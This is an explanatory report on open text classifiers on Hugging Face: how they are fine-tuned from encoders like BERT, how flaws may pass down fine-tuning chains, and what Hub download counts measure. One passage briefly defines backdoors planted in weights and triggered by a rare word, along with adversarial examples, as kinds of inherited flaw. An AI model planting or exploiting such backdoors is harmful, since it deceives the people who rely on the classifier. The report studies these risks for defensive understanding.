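# Downloads and fine-tuning of open text classifiers on Hugging Face, and what they mean for inherited flaws

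## What is an open text classifier, and how do people reuse one?

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Companies and researchers use text classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative, identify the language of a message, find hate speech, or flag attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Many of them download a model from Hugging Face instead of training one from scratch, and either run it as it is or train it further for their own purpose. Hugging Face is a company whose public site, the Hub, holds more than three million models. Qin, Li and colleagues collected 45,688 text classifiers from the Hub in January 2024 for *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024).

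Reusing a model this way saves money and data, but it may also spread flaws. A fine-tuned model begins as a copy of an existing one, so a flaw in a popular model could turn up in many others. Whether that happens depends partly on what gets copied and what changes afterwards.

### From a sentence to a probability

A text classifier usually outputs a label with a probability, according to Hugging Face's developer page *Text Classification*. In an example from *text_classification*, a documentation page for the software library MindNLP, a popular sentiment classifier labels the sentence "Director tried too much." as "negative" with a probability of 0.996. The classifier's only other label is "positive", which gets the remaining 0.004. Because there is no "neutral" label, even a plain statement of fact is classified as positive or negative.

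The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a special marker at the start. A stack of layers called the encoder then turns each token, including the marker, into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. In the smaller version of BERT, the best-known encoder, each list has 768 numbers. The marker's list is used as a summary of the whole text. A final layer multiplies this summary by a table of weights, with one row per label, to give each label a raw score.

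A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum:

P(negative) = e^(negative score) / (e^(negative score) + e^(positive score))

A probability of 0.996 means that the negative score was about 5.5 higher than the positive one, since e^5.5 is roughly 245 and 245/246 is 0.996. The label depends only on these two scores, so a change of wording that moves them far enough will flip it, even if the meaning of the sentence stays the same.

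### How a base encoder becomes a classifier

Nearly all the weights (the learned numbers) in such a classifier come from a base encoder, a general language model trained on unlabelled text. This stage, called pre-training, happens before anyone fits the model to a labelling task.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google set the pattern in *BERT* (2018). They trained a model on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels, because the answers come from the text itself.

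Three later encoders matter for the Hub's classifiers, and each changes this recipe in its own way:

- **RoBERTa.** Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pre-training at Facebook and found that BERT was "significantly undertrained". Their version keeps the hidden-word task but uses more data and larger batches.
- **DistilBERT.** Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, built a smaller model at Hugging Face by copying every second layer of BERT. They then trained it to reproduce BERT's predicted probabilities. It has 66 million weights against BERT's 110 million and keeps 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests.
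- **ELECTRA.** In *ELECTRA* (2020), a small helper model replaces some of the words with plausible substitutes, and the main model learns to mark each word as original or replaced. The developers then throw the helper away and fine-tune only the main model.

These models are old by the standards of AI, but people still use them even though chatbots can label text too. One reason is that a small encoder can outperform a larger text-generating model. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same data with the same recipe. An encoder with 400 million weights beat a generator with a billion on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the generator was given extra training as an encoder. They also note that people who work on classification still frequently use models from 2019. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues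 (November 2026) still called encoders of this kind "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing).

A base encoder can't label text until a developer adds the final layer described above and trains the model on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Hugging Face's lesson *Fine-tuning a model with the Trainer API* shows this with BERT. The software discards the layer that BERT used in pre-training, adds a new one with random weights, and displays a warning that the new layer still needs training.

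For BERT with two labels, the new part has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million existing ones. Devlin and colleagues adjusted all of these weights during fine-tuning, and none of their results took more than an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only the added layers. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) uses both methods on a French encoder, with full fine-tuning to measure the best the model can do and freezing to evaluate the encoder itself.

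Freezing the encoder and fine-tuning the whole model can both pass on flaws, but to different degrees. A frozen encoder carries over to the new classifier unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes the weights, but it starts from their values after the earlier training and usually adjusts them in small steps.

### What a model page on the Hub holds

Each model on the Hub has its own page with a folder of files. The sentiment classifier from the example above, Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, is typical. The largest item in its folder is the weights, about 67 million numbers of four bytes each, which take up 268 megabytes. The folder holds several copies of the weights, in formats for different software. It also holds the vocabulary and a 629-byte configuration file that the software uses to assemble the model.

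The publisher may also write a model card, a page that describes the model. According to Hugging Face's official guide, *Model Cards*, a card should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, biases, training data and test results. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) looked at 1.86 million models on the Hub and found a card for 67% of them.

The top of the card has a block of structured fields. One is the task label, such as "text classification", which the Hub can often fill in from the configuration file. Another is the base-model tag, where the publisher can name the parent model, meaning the model from which this one was directly made. The Hub then works out which of four relations applies:

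- a fine-tune, which is the parent after further training;
- an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that works together with the parent;
- a quantized version, which stores the parent's weights at lower precision to save space;
- a merge, which combines two or more parents.

All four count as derivatives of the parent. The tag is optional, and Qin and colleagues found it mostly empty, even where a parent existed. The page also shows a download count for the past month, which measures file requests, not people.

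An "open" text classifier is one whose weights anyone can download, but its training data is often not public. Weller and colleagues had to put together a substitute dataset to reproduce ModernBERT, a leading recent encoder, because its makers had not released theirs. Documentation is more careless for less prominent models. The card for zhanyladilkyzy's *results*, a sentiment derivative, describes the training data as "an unknown dataset" and has "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations. A user can still test such a model for flaws, but has little chance of tracing one back to the examples that caused it.

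### Three kinds of reuse

The simplest way to reuse a finished classifier is to run it unchanged. Microsoft's Azure catalogue offers the same Hugging Face sentiment model, under the name *distilbert-distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, as a service to which customers send text. The internet company Cloudflare runs a compressed copy, *distilbert-sst-2-int8*, for its own customers. This copy is technically a derivative, but it gives customers the same kind of answer. When people run a classifier unchanged, their product inherits any flaw in the file.

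A developer can also fine-tune a base encoder into a classifier. The encoder was never trained on a labelling task, so it has no wrong labels to pass on, but the classifier can still inherit the encoder's way of representing text, including any odd associations between words.

A developer can also fine-tune a finished classifier into another classifier. The final layer then comes already trained instead of starting from random numbers, as a reply in Hugging Face's forum, under *Tutorial*, explains. The developer has to replace that layer if the new task has a different number of labels. If the layer is kept, the new classifier starts with the parent's way of assigning labels as well as its representation of text, which makes this the most direct way for a flaw to pass from one to the other.

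A real sequence of models shows how these steps fit together. Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT from BERT in about 90 hours on eight graphics processors. Hugging Face then fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of some 67,000 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. Hugging Face's model card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, lists the settings as three passes through the data, 32 sentences at a time, at a learning rate of 0.00001, which makes roughly 6,300 small updates. The fine-tuned model labels 91.3% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 92.7% for a full-size BERT.

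Users have fine-tuned this SST-2 classifier in turn, and the Hub lists 141 such fine-tunes. One is *my-sentiment-model*, published by the user shahd882, with a base-model tag that names the SST-2 classifier as its parent. It was trained on the user's own upload of 50,000 examples, apparently film reviews from IMDb. The model card is an empty file, so anyone who wants to know how often the model errs, or whether it kept some fault of its parent, will have to find out for themselves. The page showed only eight downloads in the previous month, so any flaws in this particular model matter little.

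A sequence like this one, in which each model was fine-tuned from the one before, is called a fine-tuning chain. The task can also change within a chain. *Kaggle NLP with desaster tweets 01* starts from the same SST-2 classifier, including the layer that separated good film reviews from bad ones, but judging by its name, it sorts tweets about disasters. It reaches 92.3% accuracy on its evaluation data.

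### What counts as an inherited vulnerability

An inherited vulnerability is a flaw that a derivative model has because it started from the weights of a parent model with the same flaw. Finding the flaw in both models is only a first step toward showing inheritance, since two classifiers with no common ancestor can fail on the same sentence because it is hard or because both learned from similar reviews. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the derivative with a similar model that has a different parent.

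Such flaws take three main forms:

- **Weakness to altered text.** Someone swaps a word for a synonym or changes a few letters, and the classifier gives the wrong label although a reader would still understand the text the same way. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example.
- **Backdoors.** Someone plants a fault in the weights that changes the output only when a chosen signal, such as a rare word, appears in the input.
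- **Learned bias.** The classifier has picked up a link between a label and some detail that should not affect it.

The SST-2 classifier has a well-documented learned bias. Hugging Face warns on the model card that the classifier gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 when the country is Afghanistan. Analytics India Magazine reported that Aurélien Géron, who mapped the results for each country, thinks the bias may have developed during pre-training.

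If he is right, the SST-2 classifier inherited the flaw from DistilBERT, and every other classifier built on DistilBERT may have it too. If the flaw came from the film reviews instead, the models that may share it are those derived from the SST-2 classifier, and there are far fewer of them.

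## What does a Hugging Face download count measure?

The harm a flawed classifier can do depends partly on how many people rely on it, which the Hub does not record. The Hub does publish a download count for each model, but this counts requests to a server, which can come from an automated test as easily as from a company using the classifier. People often use the count as a stand-in for real use. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, for example, assumes that heavily downloaded models are "those that are used in the real world". That is probably right when the differences in download counts are very large.

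### Which requests count

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub counts only requests for certain "query files", usually the configuration file, config.json, so that one person's download of a model isn't counted once for every file. For the SST-2 sentiment classifier, the Hub therefore counts requests for a 629-byte file and ignores requests for the 268 megabytes of weights.

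When a developer's program loads the classifier with Hugging Face's own software, this is roughly what happens:

1. The program asks the Hub for config.json, and the Hub adds one to the download count.
2. The program asks for the vocabulary and the weights, which add nothing.
3. The program saves the files in a folder on the developer's computer, called a cache.
4. The next time the program runs, it normally asks the Hub whether config.json has changed. If not, it uses the saved copy, but the Hub still adds one to the count.

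The last step counts as a download because the Hub counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details about it, such as its size and version. The developer can switch the check off, in which case loading the saved copy sends no requests and doesn't increase the count.

Fetching only a classifier's configuration file adds one to its download count, but fetching only its weights through a direct link adds nothing. Hugging Face counts different files for some software libraries. With GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, every file counts, so downloading a folder of ten GGUF files adds ten to the count. This makes it risky to compare a GGUF model's download count with an ordinary classifier's.

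According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the Hub counts all downloads from a dataset by one IP address within five minutes as a single download. The rule for models has no such window, so a program that loads a classifier fifty times in five minutes can add fifty downloads.

A parent model's download count also leaves out people who get its weights through a full fine-tune, because the fine-tune has its own folder and configuration file. Adapters are different, since loading one usually means requesting the parent's files too.

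### The 30-day and all-time figures

The download count on a model's page covers the past 30 days, so it can fall as well as rise. If a test produces 3,000 requests in one afternoon, they stay in the count for 30 days and then drop out.

The Hub also keeps an all-time figure, which developers can request through its programming interface. It counts downloads since the publisher created the model's page, so it favours older models. A classifier that was popular in 2021 but that nobody uses now could still have a higher total than one that thousands of people started using last month.

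### How tests and stored copies distort the count

Suppose two companies use the SST-2 classifier in the same month. (The numbers are invented.) Company A is writing an app, and its server tests the code 100 times a day. Each test starts on a machine with an empty cache and labels one sentence. The tests add 3,000 downloads over 30 days, although no customer has used the classifier.

Company B downloads the classifier once, copies the files to 500 servers and switches off the check for new versions. It then labels ten million customer messages a day. Company B adds one download to the count in the first month and none after that, even if the servers run for years.

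If Company B had left the check on and restarted every server once a day, it would have added about 15,000 downloads a month instead of one, with the same number of customers and messages.

The count also leaves out use of copies hosted by other companies. Customers who use the SST-2 classifier through Microsoft or Cloudflare, for example, don't request any files from the Hub.

Hugging Face's own systems have also raised the count. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model had about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at the page. An employee replied that the site's service for trying out models loaded them in the ordinary way, which increased the counter at the time. AI World points out that some people may also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular.

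### Correcting for repeat downloads

The most thorough attempt to clean up the numbers is by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which outsiders can't see. They made three corrections:

- **One download per user per day.** If the same user requests a model 100 times in a day, it counts once.
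- **No models with fewer than 200 downloads.** This was meant to leave out models that hardly anyone except the developer uses. It cut the sample from 1.88 million models to 851,000, but those still accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.
- **A one-year filter.** For many of their results, a download counts only if it took place within a year of the model's creation.

The 200-download minimum makes little difference to a study of demand, but it would be a poor choice for a study of inheritance because it removes more than half of the models on the Hub, and many derivatives have few downloads. It would probably exclude shahd882's sentiment model, for example, which had eight downloads in a month.

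The paper gives two conflicting figures for total downloads. The introduction gives 1.7 billion "unique, cumulative downloads" for the whole Hub, which then had more than two million models. The abstract gives 2.2 billion for the sample of 851,000 models. A sample can't have more downloads than the whole it comes from. If 2.2 billion is 97.6% of the total, the total should be about 2.25 billion. Perhaps "unique" has a stricter meaning in the first figure, but Longpre and colleagues don't explain the gap where they give the numbers. The 2.2 billion figure is safer to quote, as long as it is tied to the 851,000 models they analysed.

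Both totals are small compared with some of the raw figures reported elsewhere. In *Report*, a post on one model's discussion page, llama-anon asked whether 758 million downloads in a month meant the counter was faulty. That is about a third of what Longpre and colleagues counted for their whole sample over five years. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed three billion downloads in six months. That figure came from the company and may include other sites, so it isn't comparable with either of the paper's totals.

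The corrections have these effects on the two invented companies, if each company counts as one user:

| Use of the SST-2 classifier | Messages labelled in a month | Raw count | One per user per day | With the one-year filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, automated tests | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Company B, checks switched off | 300 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Company B, checks left on | 300 million | about 15,000 | 30 | 0 |

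The daily limit removes most of the exaggeration, but Company A still looks 30 times as important as Company B when Company B's checks are off. No correction to the Hub's logs can fix this, because Company B's servers never appear in them. The last column has zeros because the classifier is more than a year old.

### The one-year filter and old classifiers

Longpre and colleagues introduced the one-year filter because models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, even after the daily limit. They attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading old models without doing anything useful with them. Their example is vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its automated tests, which run when developers change the code, download OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. These tests add to OPT-125M's download count although, according to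 Longpre and colleagues, few people actually use the model.

The example shows that the problem is real, but not how much of the demand for old models comes from tests. Longpre and colleagues also argue that a better or more efficient model usually comes out well within a year. That may be a fair assumption for chatbots and image generators, but it is a bad one for text classifiers, where Weller and colleagues found that people still frequently use models from 2019. Microsoft and Cloudflare would hardly offer the SST-2 classifier to paying customers if it were only good for testing. A company that has already checked a classifier on its own data also has a reason to keep it, because it would have to check any replacement too.

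The filter affects the rankings. In the paper's all-time list, which uses the filter, BERT has 2.9% of downloads and DistilBERT has 1.1%. Neither is in the list for August 2024 to August 2025, because that list includes only models created during that year, however heavily older models were used.

Longpre and colleagues note in their analysis of model sizes that Hugging Face only started recording models' creation dates in 2022. BERT and DistilBERT are older than that, so it isn't clear which year of their downloads the filter keeps.

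The one-year filter hides old classifiers, which matter more for inherited flaws because they have had more time to acquire derivatives and spread their flaws. The daily limit without that filter is a better guide, though it leaves in some automated tests. Longpre and colleagues have an online dashboard that shows the rankings with and without the filter, but it uses the public counts, which are less precise than the internal logs.

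They also have a method they call recursive model attribution, which credits each download of a derivative to the model it came from. A download of a fine-tuned DistilBERT, for example, would count towards DistilBERT. This gives a rough idea of how widely a parent model's weights have spread, but it can't show whether the derivatives inherited a particular flaw.

### Did downloads really fall in 2026?

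An all-time download total should never go down, but in June 2026 some did. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports totals that its author's program recorded daily for popular models. Between June 8 and June 13, the total for one Qwen model fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, or 8.6%. The total for a second Qwen model fell 3.6%, and the total for a DeepSeek model fell 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue its team was working on, but didn't give a cause.

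People who track downloads often work out a daily rate by subtracting yesterday's total from today's. For the first Qwen model, this method would give an average of minus 340,000 downloads a day. A smaller downward revision could go unnoticed, because it would only make growth look slower than it was.

In autumn 2026, download rates for many language models reportedly fell by about 30%. The cause is unclear. It could be a change in counting, a real drop in demand, or a change in how some widely used program checks its cache. The June problem makes a counting change plausible but isn't evidence of one, because it came months earlier and affected all-time totals, not necessarily the 30-day figures. The reports were also about language models, so they provide little evidence about whether people are using fewer text classifiers.

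Two counts of models with at least 200 downloads also suggest that the totals aren't all counted the same way. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 such models by August 2025. A year later, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported figures from Hugging Face's summer 2026 review. The Hub then had 2.96 million models, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more, half as many as before, even though the Hub had grown by a million models. Publishers may have deleted some models, but they seem unlikely to have deleted that many popular ones.

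Small mistakes in a model's settings can also make its download count wrong. Another user in the forum thread collected earlier complaints, including one about a group of models that showed zero downloads in April 2026, apparently because of how the Hub applied the counting rule for their software library. A count of zero therefore doesn't prove that nobody has downloaded a model.

### Coding agents

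Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, are AI systems that write and run programs for a user. They can also search the Hub and load models from it. Since April 2026, Hugging Face's Python library has labelled requests from agents it recognises, and Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of the labelled requests. In June 2026, Claude Code made 24% of them and Codex made 20%. Another 38% came from agents that hadn't registered a name.

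Hugging Face puts total labelled agent traffic at "tens of millions of requests so far". That count includes searches and uploads as well as downloads, and it excludes agents that contact the Hub without the Python library. The company publishes only shares, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction of all downloads, or of classifier downloads, comes from agents. Fortune reported, citing Hugging Face, that Google's models alone had 418 million downloads in 2026 by mid-August. Labelled agent traffic looks modest by comparison, but it is growing.

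Some agents make many more requests per user than others. In May 2026, the command-line version of the agent Cursor accounted for 15% of the labelled requests but only 7% of the users. Hugging Face attributes this sort of pattern to a small group of people running large automated jobs.

A coding agent can generate many more downloads per finished product than a person would, though Hugging Face calls agents "real users" of the Hub, and in a sense they are, because somebody wanted the work done. If a developer asks for a way to sort customer complaints, the agent might load five classifiers, try each on a few examples and keep one. It might then restart the program twenty times while fixing errors, and each restart could send another request to the Hub. The developer ends up with one working classifier, or none if they abandon the project.

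### What a count can support

Longpre and colleagues describe download figures as "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for broad trends and relative popularity. Comparisons are more reliable when the gap between the counts is large. Company A's test server produced 3,000 downloads a month, so a classifier with 3,000 downloads may have no more real users than one with eight. It would take a thousand such servers to produce three million downloads. Some of the downloads of a classifier with that many surely come from tests, but very probably more people want it than want the one with eight. Comparisons work best between models of the same type and format over the same month.

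A download count doesn't give the number of users, or even an upper or lower limit on it. One user can generate thousands of downloads, and a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Publishers can learn somewhat more about their own models through a paid service, described in Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, that provides logs of individual requests. From these logs, a publisher can count separate downloaders and tell GET requests from HEAD requests. The logs don't show what happens to a classifier after the first download, including whether it ever went into a product.

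Other measures can supply some of what download counts miss. Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 language models by combining each model's downloads, number of derivatives and share of the market for hosted services. If a model does well on all three, its apparent popularity is unlikely to be just a result of how the Hub counts downloads.

None of these measures shows what people use a classifier for. A student might download a hate-speech classifier for homework, and a social network might download the same file to decide which posts to remove. Each download adds one to the count, but a flaw in the classifier would matter far more in the second case.

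## How often are open text classifiers downloaded, and how concentrated is demand?

In the month before a January 2024 census, 20 text classifiers accounted for 86% of text classifier downloads on the Hub, while about 28,000 had none. Download counts are flawed, but these differences are so large that the flaws do little to change the overall pattern. Downloads across the whole Hub are also highly concentrated, and in 2026 the most downloaded models were still mostly small and old.

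### The January 2024 census

Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's API to list all 45,688 models uploaded under the text-classification label before January 12, 2024, and recorded each model's downloads for the past month. Of these models, 38.63% had at least one download, and 3.36% (1,536 models) had more than 30. The 20 most downloaded models had 72,967,027 downloads, or 86.10% of the total. The top 46, about one model in a thousand, had 94.85%.

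The total must therefore have been 72,967,027 / 0.8610, or about 84.7 million downloads in a month. The top 46 had about 80.4 million of these, which left 4.4 million for the other 45,642 classifiers. That is an average of 96 each, but these downloads were very unevenly spread too:

| Classifiers | Number of models | Downloads in the month | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 73.0 million | 3.6 million |
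| Ranks 21 to 46 | 26 | 7.4 million | 285,000 |
| Others with more than 30 downloads | 1,490 | at least 3.9 million | at least 2,600 |
| 1 to 30 downloads | about 16,100 | at most 480,000 | at most 30 |
| No downloads | about 28,000 | 0 | 0 |

The limits in the table follow from the fourth row. About 16,100 classifiers had no more than 30 downloads each, so together they had at most about 480,000. The rest of the 4.4 million downloads must have gone to the 1,490 classifiers above them. The 1,536 classifiers with more than 30 downloads therefore had at least 99.4% of the total.

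Qin and colleagues are too generous in taking the 38.63% as a sign of "widespread attention", because one download in a month could come from a publisher testing their own upload. Only about one classifier in 30 exceeded 30 downloads. That threshold is more useful because a program that loads a classifier once a day for 30 days won't exceed it.

### Which classifiers led in 2024

The paper gives download counts for several of the leading classifiers. The shares below are of the estimated total of 84.7 million.

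| Rank | Classifier | What it judges | Downloads in the month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest | sentiment of tweets | 8,622,648 | 10.2% |
| 5 | distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english | sentiment of film reviews | 6,849,685 | 8.1% |
| 6 to 11 | distilroberta-finetuned-financial-news-sentiment-analysis | sentiment of financial news | 5,732,795 | 6.8% |
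| 12 | twitter-roberta-base-sentiment | sentiment of tweets | 1,744,622 | 2.1% |
| 13 | bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment | sentiment of product reviews | 1,552,518 | 1.8% |
| 14 | finbert | sentiment of financial text | 1,368,118 | 1.6% |
| 16 | twitter-xlm-roberta-base-sentiment | sentiment of tweets in several languages | 1,084,083 | 1.3% |
| 27 | xlm-roberta-base-language-detection | language of a text | 502,579 | 0.6% |
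| 44 | sentiment-roberta-large-english | sentiment of English text | 117,489 | 0.1% |
| 46 | roberta-large-mnli | whether one sentence follows from another | 95,071 | 0.1% |

At least seven of the top 20 were sentiment classifiers, and these seven had 27 million downloads, or 32% of the total. The classifiers in second, third and fourth place must each have had between 6.8 million and 8.6 million downloads, so the top five had between 43% and 49% of the total.

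Demand falls off quickly after that. The classifier in 46th place had about 1/91 as many downloads as the leader, but was still in the top 0.1%. The classifier in 133rd place had 12,363 downloads.

The paper names two different models as the most downloaded. In its ranking, the top model is twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest, from the research group CardiffNLP. In its description of the attack experiments, it is the financial-news classifier published by the user mrm8488. The second claim can't be right, because the financial-news classifier had 5.7 million downloads, fewer than the fifth-ranked model's 6.8 million. Qin and colleagues also say they reached 20 models by adding the most downloaded model and the most reused one to 18 others, but the financial-news classifier was already among the 18. They probably meant the CardiffNLP model.

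This ranking is nearly three years old, so it can't show which classifiers lead today. A new census would need to check which models carry the text-classification label. A reranker scores how well a document answers a search query, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. Developers often build both like a classifier, by adding a small final layer to a language model. If publishers or the Hub moved a popular reranker to another label, downloads of "text classifiers" would fall by millions even if nobody stopped using the model.

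### How to measure concentration

Three common measures describe how unevenly downloads are spread, and they can give very different impressions of the same data:

- **Top-k share.** This is the share of all downloads that goes to the k most downloaded models. The top-20 share for text classifiers in January 2024 was 86.10%.
- **Herfindahl-Hirschman index.** Square each model's share of downloads and add up the squares. The index is 1 if one model has every download and close to 0 if many models have small shares. Economists often multiply it by 10,000, but Longpre and colleagues use the scale from 0 to 1.
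- **Gini coefficient.** Take the difference in downloads between every pair of models, add up the differences, and divide by the number of models times the total downloads. The result is 0 if all models have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one model out of many has them all.

Suppose a site has five classifiers with 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1 downloads. The top-2 share is 90%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

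0.70² + 0.20² + 0.06² + 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.53

The differences between the ten possible pairs add up to 310, so the Gini coefficient is 310 / (5 × 100) = 0.62.

Now suppose students upload five more classifiers that nobody downloads:

| Measure | Five classifiers | Ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 share | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the top 20% of models | 70% | 90% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.53 | 0.53 |
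| Gini coefficient | 0.62 | 0.81 |

When a site hosts more models that nobody downloads, the Gini coefficient and the share of downloads going to "the top x% of models" go up, even if users keep downloading the same models in the same numbers. The top-2 share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index don't change, because they depend only on the models that people download.

For the real classifiers in the 2024 census, the Gini coefficient of downloads was at least 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. Much of that inequality comes from the 28,000 models with no downloads. The download counts for individual classifiers, combined with the top-20 and top-46 shares, imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between about 0.054 and 0.066, the same as if 15 to 18 equally popular classifiers shared all the downloads.

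No single classifier dominated demand, as even the most downloaded one had only a tenth of the downloads. However, a small group did, with the top 46 classifiers accounting for about 95% of downloads. The group's share is more useful for thinking about flaws, because it shows how much of the demand someone could have covered by testing those 46.

### The Hub as a whole

Longpre and colleagues found that encoder-only text models accounted for 76.8% of all Hub downloads before late 2022. When they grouped models by output instead, those that produce labels or embeddings accounted for 75.2%. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text and lets software compare texts by meaning. The average model had 217 million weights, about twice as many as BERT.

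Three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. Longpre and colleagues report Herfindahl-Hirschman indexes for 2021 of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these numbers are probably swapped. The United States alone had over 60% of downloads, which puts the country index above 0.36, and three companies with at most 60% between them can't produce a developer index of 0.6.

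After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, models of its type grew from less than 1% of downloads to 20% in a year. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 also grew, from about 20% to more than half.

These trends use the one-year filter, so they show that more developers now produce popular new models, but not that people have stopped using old ones. Counts without the filter suggest that many people still use them. More than 74% of Google's downloads come from old models, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, and BERT models alone account for 64%.

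A review of the Hub that Hugging Face published in August 2026 supports this. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports from it that no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all-time downloads. This group includes most encoders, but also small models for images, speech and text generation.

According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, the 83% covers only models whose pages state their size. This could leave out many models, because Longpre and colleagues found a stated size for only 23.6% of the models they studied and estimated most of the others from file sizes. With these estimates included, they still found that small models were popular. Hugging Face (2026) reports from their data that the median size of downloaded models rose only from 326 million weights in 2023 to 406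 million in 2025. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period, because a minority of downloads went to very large language models.

The 2026 review also found that 1.5% of the Hub's models had 99.2% of downloads, as 华尔街见闻 reported. The Hub has 2.96 million models, so 1.5% is about 44,000, nearly as many as in the whole 2024 census of text classifiers. The figure shows that almost all models are unpopular, but gives little information about how downloads are divided among the popular ones.

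In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models as of July 9, 2026. The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ranked first, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. That is three times as many as all text classifiers together had in a month in the 2024 census. theCUBE Research reports about 1.55 billion downloads of the same model over seven months of 2026, an average of about 220 million a month, so the July figure doesn't seem to be an unusual spike.

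| Models counted | Period | Leading group | Share of downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,688 text classifiers | month to January 2024 | top 20 | 86.1% | Qin and colleagues |
| 45,688 text classifiers | month to January 2024 | top 46 | 94.9% | Qin and colleagues |
| 3,000 most downloaded models | July 2026 | top 10 | 24.8% | Friedman |
| 3,000 most downloaded models | July 2026 | top 100 | 53.4% | Friedman |
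| 3,000 most downloaded models | July 2026 | top 500 | 79.1% | Friedman |
| All models on the Hub | summer 2026 review | top 1.5%, about 44,000 | 99.2% | theCUBE Research |

Friedman calculates a Gini coefficient of about 0.78, well below the minimum of 0.995 for text classifiers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Friedman's sample of 3,000 models leaves out millions with few or no downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a fairer comparison. Calculated from the shares in the table, it is between about 0.01 and 0.02 for the 3,000 models. By that measure, demand for text classifiers in 2024 was more concentrated than demand for popular models in general in 2026. This is to be expected, since the Hub covers many tasks and someone who needs speech recognition won't download a sentiment classifier instead.

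### A mistaken figure for the top 200 models

According to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, the 200 most downloaded models make up 0.01% of the Hub and account for 49.6% of all downloads. This appears to be a misreading of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, in which 2,875 models account for that 49.6%. They listed the 200 most downloaded models for each of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. Many models made the list more than once, so the lists contain only 2,875 different models, each of which appeared in 18 weeks on average.

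The four people who wrote the spring report also helped write the paper, so they probably didn't reach exactly 49.6% by a separate calculation. The correct group is more than 14 times larger and makes up about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub.

The top 200 may still have had about half of the Hub's raw downloads in July 2026. In the sample that Friedman used, the top 100 alone had 53.4%, though their share of the whole Hub would be somewhat lower. The 49.6% figure doesn't support this estimate, because it covers five years and counts each user at most once a day per model.

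### Why demand piles up

The way people search probably helps popular models stay popular. Users can sort the Hub by downloads or likes, which makes the models near the top easier to find. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning From the Best* that people are also more likely to build on these models.

The ranking's effect depends on how closely users follow it. Suppose classifier A has 60 downloads and an equally good classifier B has 40. If each new user chooses A or B with a probability equal to its current share, A can expect to keep 60% of the total. If the next 100 users all choose the top classifier, A will have 160 of 200 downloads, or 80%. So the ranking can preserve an early lead, but it increases the leader's expected share only if new users choose the leader at a higher rate than its current share.

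Wu and colleagues studied what popular models have in common and didn't measure this effect. They took a snapshot of the Hub from February 28, 2026, and removed models that were less than 180 days old, had less than 300 mebibytes of files, or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909 of 2.67 million. They compared the most downloaded 10% with the bottom 80%, leaving out the 10% in between to make the difference between the groups clearer.

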